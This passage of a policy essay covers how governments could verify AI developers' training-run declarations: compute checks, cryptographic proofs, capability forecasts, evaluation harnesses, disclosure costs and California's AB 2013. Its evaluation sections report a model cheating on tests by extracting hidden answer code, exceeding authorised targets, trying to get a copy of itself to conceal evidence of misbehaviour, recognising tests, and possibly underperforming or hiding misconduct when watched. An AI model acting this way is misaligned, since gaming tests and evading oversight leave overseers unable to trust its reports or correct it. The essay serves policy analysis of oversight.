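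By the simple formula, OPEN-1B took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. The EU's threshold is about 2,600 times higher, and California's is ten times the EU's. The slowdown may be a bigger obstacle than this gap in size. Ordinary software trained the same design about five times faster, or nearly seven times faster if the time spent computing the hashes is included. At that rate, a 90-day run would take at least 15 months. *A system overview* sets a target for verification to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Su and colleagues' method is much closer to that target, but they tested it only on models that others had already pre-trained.

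Some of the slowdown should be avoidable. Calculating the hashes took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step, partly because the software first moved the data off the AI chips. Gensyn plans to remove that step. In the meantime, reproducible training would distort the compute check. OPEN-1B's utilisation was about 5%, far below the usual 20 to 60%, so developers should state on the form whether they used reproducible-training software.

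These experiments all used datasets that existed before training, so they don't show whether the checks work for reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't cover it. A developer could file a hash of each batch of the model's attempts before training on it, so that it couldn't later change the record of what the model learned from. But the verifier would also have to generate the attempts again to confirm that the model produced them. Rounding is a problem here too, because a model's output can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once, as *DiFR* (2025) explains. Special software can remove this variation, but only if the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same.

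### Checking files that the verifier can't see

Most of these methods verify a record but do not keep it secret. In Xia and colleagues' method, the auditor sees the checkpoints and the data needed for the check. Su and colleagues' method does not keep data private during a dispute, and OPEN-1B's files are public. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier can be trusted with the developer's secrets.

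A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could remove that assumption. The developer would translate each step of training into a long list of equations. A program would then prove that the developer has weights and data that satisfy the equations and match the hashes the developer filed. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights or the data.

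Producing such proofs takes a great deal of computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs for VGG-11, an image-recognition model. At that speed, proving all of OPEN-1B's steps would take 3.4 years, even if each were as small as the VGG-11 step. Most of them covered 1,152 passages of about 4,000 tokens each. Sampling would help here too, because proving 300 steps at the same speed would take less than five days. Xia and colleagues describe VeriML, a 2021 system in which the developer commits to every step but proves only a random selection.

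Researchers have since extended zero-knowledge proofs to language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties a proof of fine-tuning to separate hashes of the dataset and the training rules. A verifier can also check that the developer kept to data quotas, even when the choice of data is private. This is close to what a declaration would need to show compliance with a rule on training data. But Xia and colleagues caution that a developer could cheat if the equations behind a proof don't fully represent the training step. In June 2026, Su and colleagues still considered proof systems too resource-intensive and difficult for routine training of large models. *A system overview* treats them as a fallback until they mature.

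Secure hardware is faster, and some Nvidia chips have a feature that lets only approved code run and hides the data while the code is running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect simple versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. They call the alternative, a data centre that both sides trust and can use to repeat each other's work, "a tall order". They also argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

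A regulator checking companies in its own country has an easier task, since it can enter the building and punish an inspector who leaks. It could bring its own computer to the developer's site, repeat a few segments there and leave the computer behind to be wiped. For a model like OPEN-1B, the regulator could use an ordinary desktop, because RepOps gives the same results on consumer hardware. A model the size of V4-Pro would need a small cluster. Just holding one 16-terabyte checkpoint in memory would take 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

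## How far declared capabilities can be trusted

A verifier could confirm everything a developer declared about its data and code and still not know what the finished model can do. The developer can declare the model's capabilities both before and after the run. Beforehand, it can only forecast them, and even a careful forecast can be wrong. Afterward, it can test them, but the score depends heavily on how it runs the test.

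### Predicting the loss

Developers make forecasts by extending the trend in their small scaling experiments to the full-size model. They can predict the loss best, which is a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which in simpler letters is:

L = E + m / P^a + n / D^b

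- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became.
- P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens.
- m, n, a and b are constants that the developer estimates from its small runs.

If b were 0.3, training on ten times as many tokens would halve the last term, and another tenfold increase would halve it again. The gains shrink at a predictable rate.

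Estimating the constants can take many small training runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The forecast was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but they could see no trend with only 4 or 16. They warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and their test model was only about eight times the size of the largest model used for the fit. A developer that declares a forecast should therefore state how many small runs it used and how large those models were.

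### From loss to abilities

A model's loss is a poor guide to what an official wants to know, such as whether the model can plan a cyberattack. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance stayed flat, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear trend, or got worse.

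A trend can also disappear when another team repeats the work. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the scores of one team's models improved along a smooth curve, while those of another team's models rose and fell. The teams' methods differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The 2025 paper uses data from existing studies and acknowledges that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

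Sudden jumps in capability are the hardest to predict, because small models may score no better than chance and give no sign of the jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) shows that such forecasts are still limited. It covers 466 runs of a toy system in which an ability appears abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, and uncertainty ranges fitted to one kind of run did not hold for another.

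Rare failures are also hard to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured how likely models were to begin an answer with a forbidden word. It used results from 44 prompts to predict the highest probability for any single prompt in much larger sets. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low for at least one set size. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true figure, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier to predict.

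### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Once a reinforcement learning run is under way, its results can follow a predictable curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results followed the prediction closely.

That is encouraging, but the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the forecast covered only a doubling of compute. The curve's ceiling also depended on engineering details. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings. A developer that hasn't settled its method before the run can't know which ceiling applies.

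Training a model on one subject has less predictable effects on its performance in others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. A developer that trains a model on mathematics might therefore predict its mathematics score quite well but misjudge its grasp of biology, which could matter more to a government.

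Forecasts may improve if developers update them during the run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes a method that uses measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Given one case that later involves reward hacking and one that doesn't, the method ranks them correctly about 82% of the time. The survey adds that the internal mechanisms for an ability sometimes form before the ability appears in tests.

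### More capability from less training compute

A regulator that distrusts capability forecasts may also misjudge capability if it relies on the compute total instead. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Ranking the two models by declared FLOP would have put them in the wrong order.

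According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI spent more on the later stages of training a smaller model. Roughly, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new reasoning training could achieve what had previously taken $200 million. These are estimates, since OpenAI hasn't published the totals. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than GPT-4.5, but a declaration covering only the final run would have shown a decrease.

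The mismatch went beyond one company. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though compute for the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues also find that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, which they attribute partly to synthetic data and to computation done when a model is used.

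Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published charts to compare letting a model work longer on each question with giving it more reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much compute per question typically raises a test score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Reinforcement learning gains only about half as much per tenfold increase, so the same improvement takes 10,000 times as much training compute.

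Epoch AI replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably made it more efficient since. It also points out that training can teach a model to solve tasks that it otherwise couldn't, however long it thought. But even if Ord's ratio is inaccurate, the declared total leaves out this extra computing.

The total training compute is still useful to forecasters. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) had to use models' release dates to predict their scores, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. A verifier with several years of confidential declarations could try to make better predictions from the declared totals.

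### One model with very different scores

Once the model exists, the developer can replace its forecast with a measurement. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two best scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

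| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's features | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort, and the higher-scoring runs cost less, so a verifier who knew only the budget would have guessed wrong about which score was higher. Many journalists made a similar mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this.

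OpenAI argues in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way. A verifier comparing developers needs the common harness, while one worried about misuse needs to know the most anyone could get out of the model. The form should therefore ask for both scores.

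The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

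| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a law required extra safeguards above a time horizon of 24 hours, the developer could declare 11.3 hours and avoid them, or 71 hours and have to apply them, without falsifying any data.

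A declared score therefore needs several other entries beside it:

| What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model solved 3.8% of one set of puzzles before reinforcement learning and 9.9% after it |
| Harness, tools and instructions | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, and METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats |
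| Computing budget and number of attempts | The same Qwen model, before reinforcement learning, solved 3.8% of the puzzles in one attempt and 34.0% within 1,024 |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 |
| Safeguards on or off | OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases |

OpenAI compares that 48% with 0% for Astra. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether Astra's safeguards were on, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

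### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete description of the testing procedure isn't enough if the model behaves differently when tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is evidence that models can recognise tests, but METR doesn't estimate how much any of it changed the test results.

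A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills might deliberately do badly, which would make the declared score too low. If it recognised a test of conduct, it might behave unusually well, and the developer would declare too few violations. A violation rate of 0% can't by itself show whether a model is well behaved or hiding its misbehaviour.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model showed far less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

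A form can at least collect some of the relevant facts, such as how often the model's chain of thought mentioned being tested and whether training had penalised the model for what it wrote there. Such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions, and METR credits OpenAI with avoiding them.

### Confirming which model took the test

A dishonest developer could also test a weaker model and declare the score as the real one's. Verifying the authenticity of evaluations is the third of the policy goals that Scher and Thiergart examine. They identify three difficulties, which are testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having a test that works. For the first two, they suggest secure chips that run only approved code, despite their doubts about how well existing ones would resist a state. With a cryptographic commitment to the final checkpoint, the check could go as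 follows:

1. The developer loads the model into the secure chips, which compute a hash of its weights and code.
2. The verifier compares this with the hash filed at the end of training. If they match, the chips hold the declared model.
3. The chips run the test and release a signed score. The verifier doesn't see the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions.
4. After release, the verifier repeats the hash comparison on chips that serve customers, in case the developer has swapped the model.

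The signed record also has to cover the harness and its settings, because the hash of Astra's weights would be the same for both of its scores. Any later training would change the weights and therefore the hash, so the verifier would know that the old score might no longer apply. But the procedure can't make a bad test informative. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluations to be at an early stage, so a verifier may get an authentic score that reveals little about the risk.

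### What outside testers get today

Outside testers currently work with much less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API. It also answered a questionnaire about risks and supplied a guide to setting up its harness. An API lets a tester send questions to the company's servers and receive answers, but it doesn't show which weights produced them.

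METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that it and OpenAI informally understood the review to be for confidential information only, and that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same terms for its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

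Because its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was so uncertain, METR relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. Its conclusion may well be right, but a verifier shouldn't count it as fully independent confirmation of what OpenAI declared. The form should name the outside testers, describe their access and state whether the developer could block their findings.

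### Holding a forecast against the result

Belfield wants forecasts on the form partly because even a poor forecast can be useful if governments later compare it with the result. Governments could also compare a company that gave clear, accurate information with one that was vague.

This is a good reason to ask for forecasts, provided they are specific enough to be proved wrong. A forecast of "advanced cyber capabilities" would fit almost any result. A useful forecast specifies the test, the harness, the computing budget and the scoring rule, and gives a range with a probability. The developer then has to use the same procedure after training. Otherwise, a developer that had forecast 60% for Astra could report the 62.7% result and leave out the 99.9% result.

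Judging a forecaster also takes more than a few forecasts. Suppose a developer gives ranges that it says have an 80% chance of containing the result, but they contain it only half the time. After five forecasts, there is a 19% chance that at least four were right, which would make the developer look reliable. After 20, the chance that at least 16 were right is under 1%. A company may train only one or two flagship models a year, so the form should ask for forecasts on many tests per model. Scores on similar tests tend to rise together, though, so 20 tests would provide less evidence than 20 independent forecasts.

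The verifier should also compare each forecast with a simple guess, such as the previous model's score. Such guesses can be hard to beat. In one experiment in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), three AI models predicted how scores would develop during a run, and overall none did measurably better than repeating the last score. A company's own staff know more about their run and may do better, but their past forecasts should show this.

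Fining developers for wrong forecasts would encourage them to give ranges too wide to be useful. A better rule would require an explanation, and perhaps more testing, when a result falls well outside the range. A developer might still forecast too low if doing so spared it some duties. The European Commission creates that incentive by accepting forecast test results from developers that contest their model's systemic-risk status. Forecasts of individual abilities fail often enough that the Commission should wait for the actual results before it grants an exemption.

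## What each item costs the developer to disclose

Disclosure can take up staff time, help a developer's competitors, make a run easier to attack, or expose the company to lawsuits and fines. These burdens vary by item. A regulator can add a question about forecasts to a form in a few minutes, but the developer then has to answer it for 20 tests, and the answers reveal something about its business to anyone who sees them. Training dates take little time to write down but could tell a rival when to expect a new model. A list of training data could be used in a lawsuit against the developer.

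### Staff time

The US Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that its 2024 reporting rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, the department's upper estimate of how many would have to report, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks' work for one person. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours.

CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, replied that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, but gave no figure of its own. Even if the work took ten times as long, it would occupy fewer than two full-time employees and, at a hypothetical $200 an hour, cost about $670,000 a year. Even that would be small compared with the cost of a run that would have to be reported, since Arcee's Trinity Large cost roughly $20 million with little more than a hundredth of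 the compute at the American rule's reporting threshold.

Belfield's argument that companies already hold the information is convincing for dates, chip counts and planned compute, which a company needs to book a cluster. It is less convincing for written explanations, which engineers have to draft and lawyers will want to read. The Commerce Department's list of questions was also open-ended, so companies couldn't know in advance how much they would have to write.

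Much of CCIA's advice would save time without hiding anything. CCIA asked for consistent guidance on counting compute, a list of activities that don't count as training, and a standard questionnaire that the industry could comment on. Its request for reports once or twice a year rather than quarterly is harder to accept. If an annual notice covered only the next six months, a run that began in the other half of the year could finish before officials heard about it. A separate notice for each large run would be better for both sides, since a company that trains one or two such models a year would file fewer reports than it would quarterly, and officials would get each one in time.

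The hours matter more for small developers. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned that the rule could disproportionately burden open-source projects, which don't fit ordinary ideas of who owns or possesses a model. The department expected only well-resourced technology companies to exceed its threshold, but the burden would be a real concern under a threshold as low as Scher and colleagues' 10^22 FLOP.

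### What companies choose not to publish

Companies' behaviour gives some idea of which items they consider valuable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may come from changes in the scoring, because the researchers replaced many indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several others.

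The results for individual items are more informative:

- **Compute and hardware.** Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs had published a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP and an energy figure in 2024, then disclosed neither in 2025, although it was still one of the three most open companies.
- **Data.** Companies also scored poorly on how they acquired their training data and what the data contained.
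- **Size and architecture.** Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for basic information about the model.
- **Evaluations.** Most companies published test results for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Developers therefore seem to lose little by disclosing capability results and much more by disclosing training inputs. Most leading developers have stopped publishing their training compute, which also suggests this. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download their models, yet they scored only 26 and 32. A company that releases its weights can hide little about the model's size, so what it still keeps secret must be mostly other information.

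But silence shows only that a company would rather not publish. If publishing its compute total earns it nothing, a company will keep quiet whether it expects to lose $1,000 or $1 billion. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies try to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to do better. In 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports, several disclosed their FLOP and hardware for the first time, so they apparently had not considered the figures too dangerous to release. A year later, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report had dropped from 74% to 30%.

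The index also measures what companies publish, whereas a declaration can be confidential. A rival can use a compute total to estimate what the model cost and how capable it may be, but an official can't use it to build a competing product. IBM scored 95, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on training inputs as the rest. This suggests that some kinds of business can be open about inputs, though perhaps not those racing to release the most capable model.

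### Training data and California's AB 2013

Developers may have legal as well as commercial reasons not to disclose their training data. Belfield mentions the allegation that companies hide their datasets because the details could reveal copied material and supply evidence for lawsuits. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including for models released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's twelve topics, which the table groups by what they might cost to disclose.

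| Topics in AB 2013 | Likely main cost | Use to a verifier of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Legal exposure | May reveal a forbidden source |
| Presence of copyrighted, trademarked or patented material; whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Legal exposure | Little, unless the rule concerns copyright |
| Presence of personal information; presence of aggregate consumer information | Legal exposure | Little, unless the rule concerns privacy |
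| Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers; types of data points | Help to competitors | Rough check on data volume |
| How the data serve the system's purpose; cleaning and other processing | Help to competitors | Clues to capabilities and to the removal of hazardous material |
| Use of synthetic data | Help to competitors | Reason to ask how much compute it took |
| Period of collection; dates of first use in development | Help to competitors | Limits on when training could have started |

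The disclosures that carry the most legal risk are mostly the ones a verifier of compute or safety rules needs least. A declaration form could omit copyright and licensing and still include a question about whether the data contain biological sequences, which AB 2013 doesn't mention by name. Some legal risk would remain, because a copyright owner could use even a plain list of sources against the developer.

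On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block the law. The next day it published a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more. The suit is a useful test of the claim that disclosure does harm, because the company had to explain the harm to a judge.

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He considered three claims:

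- **Trade secrets.** xAI argued that the law would destroy the value of its secrets without compensation, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI hadn't claimed that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of its "generalizations and hypotheticals".
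- **Free speech.** The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, since they help customers to choose between products. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He found it implausible that no customer could make use of the information, but thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning this claim once both sides had produced more evidence.
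- **Vagueness.** xAI complained that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point". The judge noted that xAI used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and that the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for now.

xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its view that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom". At a hearing on 18 November 2026 the appeal judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They pointed to recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. By 28 November they hadn't published a ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

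xAI's failure to describe a specific harm weakens the claim that a summary is costly, but the judge ruled on the company's arguments so far and didn't measure the harm itself. The reasoning also applies best to summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, compares the summary to an ingredient label. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains why the level of detail matters. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing the filter that gives it an advantage, much as a food label doesn't reveal the recipe. A declaration that required the training code or the exact mixture of data would come much closer to the recipe, and xAI's argument would then be stronger.

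### How companies have complied

OpenAI and Anthropic published their California summaries without a court fight, and Hattingh thinks it would be highly unusual for information at that level of detail to count as a trade secret. The burden on developers is light partly because the law demands little. LawAI notes that AB 2013 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own. When LawAI wrote, California's attorney general hadn't issued guidance or taken action against anyone. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings. She might learn a dataset's name and when it was collected, but the law doesn't expressly entitle her to a searchable list of works.

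The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, separate from the confidential form they keep for the AI Office. The summary must follow a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template is more specific about web data than California's law, since large developers must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Developers report the size of the data only in broad bands and don't have to list individual works. For models that were on the market before August 2025, they have until August 2027 to comply.

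It is too early to tell how much the EU duty will reveal. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than others in 2025, but most of the difference came from information on how people use the models, such as usage policies, rather than from training data or compute.

Public summaries are a poor substitute for a declaration because they appear with the model, months after a verifier would want notice of the run, and their ranges are too wide for a compute check. But they show that large developers can describe their data in general terms without obvious damage to their business. A regulator could reasonably treat that level of detail as the minimum for a confidential form.

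### Whether a declared site becomes a target

The main drawback of declaring hardware is the security risk. Belfield acknowledges that naming the cluster used for a run might invite cyberattacks, but argues that the locations of the largest runs will become increasingly obvious anyway, because satellite images show gas turbines and connections to power plants. He is probably right about the locations, since Epoch AI already tracks large data centres in public.

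A declaration would also link a site to a particular training run and its dates. A map might show ten sites where a developer could be training its next model, but a spy who saw the declaration would learn which site has the new weights and in which months to look for them. The site, run and dates therefore need more protection together than any of them needs alone.

Baker and colleagues consider cluster ownership much less sensitive than cluster use, but their precedent, the superpowers' exchange of nuclear base locations, mainly concerns the risk of military attack. A state with satellites can find a gigawatt data centre on its own, so it would learn little from a list of sites. A thief who wants the weights needs information such as the network's weak points or the names of staff with access, which would be in the developer's description of its safeguards.

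Safeguards are therefore the item for which security most clearly outweighs other concerns about disclosure. Belfield would let a company say publicly only that its security meets its commitments. The company would tell its home government which of RAND's five security levels it works at and give further details of how it protects the site, the staff and the weights. A verifier could read those details on the developer's premises and take away only a note of whether they met the required standard.

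The verifier's own files are also a risk. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", yet it proposed that companies send their first notices by email. CCIA asked for a secure way to submit them and for rules that limit collection to essential data. A spy who broke into the register could learn what the whole American industry intends to train in the next six months, rather than just one company's plans. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can leak secrets and concentrate information and power, which is one reason they limit it to large-scale computing. A short form is safer partly because it leaves less in the register to steal.

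Confidential files can also become public lawfully. The Defense Production Act would have kept the American declarations confidential unless the president decided that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. CCIA also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests.

### What each way of cutting the cost takes from the verifier

**Restricted recipients.** If only the verifier receives the form, it still gets every entry but loses unpaid help from outsiders who could spot errors. An engineer at a cloud company, for example, could object to a false chip count only if she could see the declaration. The developer benefits considerably because competitors learn nothing from the form, and Belfield notes that giving such information to a government shouldn't raise the antitrust problems that a private exchange among rivals could.

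A confidential form may also be easier to defend in American courts. PPC Land reports that Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, not to report to the government. Under a recent appeals court ruling, courts apply their strictest test to such duties unless the speech is commercial. Hattingh thinks disclosing only to regulators might serve some of the public's interest, and would burden the company less.

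Keeping the declaration confidential is also better than letting developers leave out whatever they call a trade secret. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act allow such omissions in the documents they require companies to publish. In a declaration, the same exemption would let a developer withhold the figure the verifier needs.

Some information loses most of its commercial value with time, so a developer can limit the harm of disclosing it by waiting. Once a model is on sale, for example, rivals know roughly when its training ended, and publishing the training dates then would do the developer almost no harm. But a government that received the dates only at release would have had no warning, so delay suits the public version of a declaration but not the verifier's copy. Delay also does little to reduce legal exposure, because a copyright owner may be just as interested in a dataset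 two years later.

**Ranges.** The EU's documentation form gives national authorities ranges for several entries, and the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts ranges for some chemical production. A range can be enough to apply a threshold if one end of the range is the threshold, but it can be nearly useless for other checks. If a cluster could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations during a run, a declared total of "between 10^26 and 10^27" would imply utilisation of anywhere from 13% to an impossible 128%.

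Vague dates cause a similar problem. A run "from March to May" could have lasted 32 days or 92. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the 60-day difference amounts to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for two undeclared runs at the American threshold. Rounding compute to two significant figures hides almost nothing from a competitor, but it avoids arguments about precision. Wider ranges belong in whatever the developer publishes.

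A cryptographic commitment suits the code and the full dataset, which a verifier may never need to see. It suits forecasts less well. If the developer reveals a committed forecast only at release, the verifier can judge its accuracy, but the government has had no chance to prepare for what it predicted.

A short answer is easy to guess from its hash unless the developer adds a random string before hashing. There are only 360 possible totals with two significant figures between 10^24 and 10^28, and a rival could try them all in a moment. The verifier also can't compare a hashed number with anything or ask a question about it. For a single figure, it is simpler to tell the verifier and rely on confidentiality.

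The table gives the least burdensome form of each item that would still let a verifier enforce a compute threshold and prepare for large runs. Unless an entry mentions publication, the developer would give the information to the verifier in confidence.

| Item | Main cost | Cheapest adequate form |
|---|---|---|
| Compute total | Help to competitors | Two significant figures, with the method, chip-hours and number format |
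| Hardware and location | Security risk | Exact sites, owners and chip counts, through a secure channel |
| Dates | Help to competitors | Exact days, which the developer can publish at release |
| Data sources and volume | Legal exposure for sources, help to competitors for volume | Token count, answers about named hazardous types of data, and a commitment to the full dataset |
| Architecture and code | Help to competitors | Total and active parameters, a yes-or-no answer on hidden reasoning, and a commitment to the code |
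| Expected capabilities | Help to competitors | Forecast ranges for named tests |
| Evaluation results | Staff time | Scores with the test settings, which the developer can publish at release, except for details that could help an attacker |
| Safeguards | Security risk | A statement that the developer meets a named standard, with the details open to inspection on its premises |

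## What arms-control treaties required states to declare

For decades, treaties have required governments to declare chemical plants, nuclear explosions and missiles to one another. These treaties give some idea of how much detail verifiers needed, even from states with military or commercial secrets. The history of nuclear testing also shows how much damage leaving out a few figures can do.

### Chemical plants

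The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help make weapons but also have some industrial uses. For these, the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to name the site, its owner and its address, and to give each plant's building number, main activities and production capacity. The state must also declare the exact amount of each chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year, and for what purpose.

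The treaty's secretariat receives all of this, but other member states can request only part of it, including who owns a plant, where it is and which chemical it handles. They can't request the amounts, the plant's capacity or the purposes, so a competitor's government can't use the declarations to find out how much a company makes or where it sells. A register of training runs could also show different entries to different readers, as the EU's form does. It should probably not copy the treaty's choice of which to share, because a training run's address and dates are sensitive together, while a chemical plant's address reveals little.

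Each state also reports its national totals, with imports and exports broken down by country. One state's declared exports should therefore match another's declared imports. A verifier of training runs could likewise compare a cloud company's report with its customer's.

According to UK government guidance for companies (2025), the amounts that trigger a Schedule 2 declaration are a tenth of those that allow inspections. For one group of chemicals, a site must declare above 1 tonne and may be inspected above 10 tonnes. If a site handles 12 tonnes and declares 9, it avoids inspection but stays on the register, and officials can compare the declared amount with its capacity. To stay off the register, it would have to hide at least 11 of its 12 tonnes.

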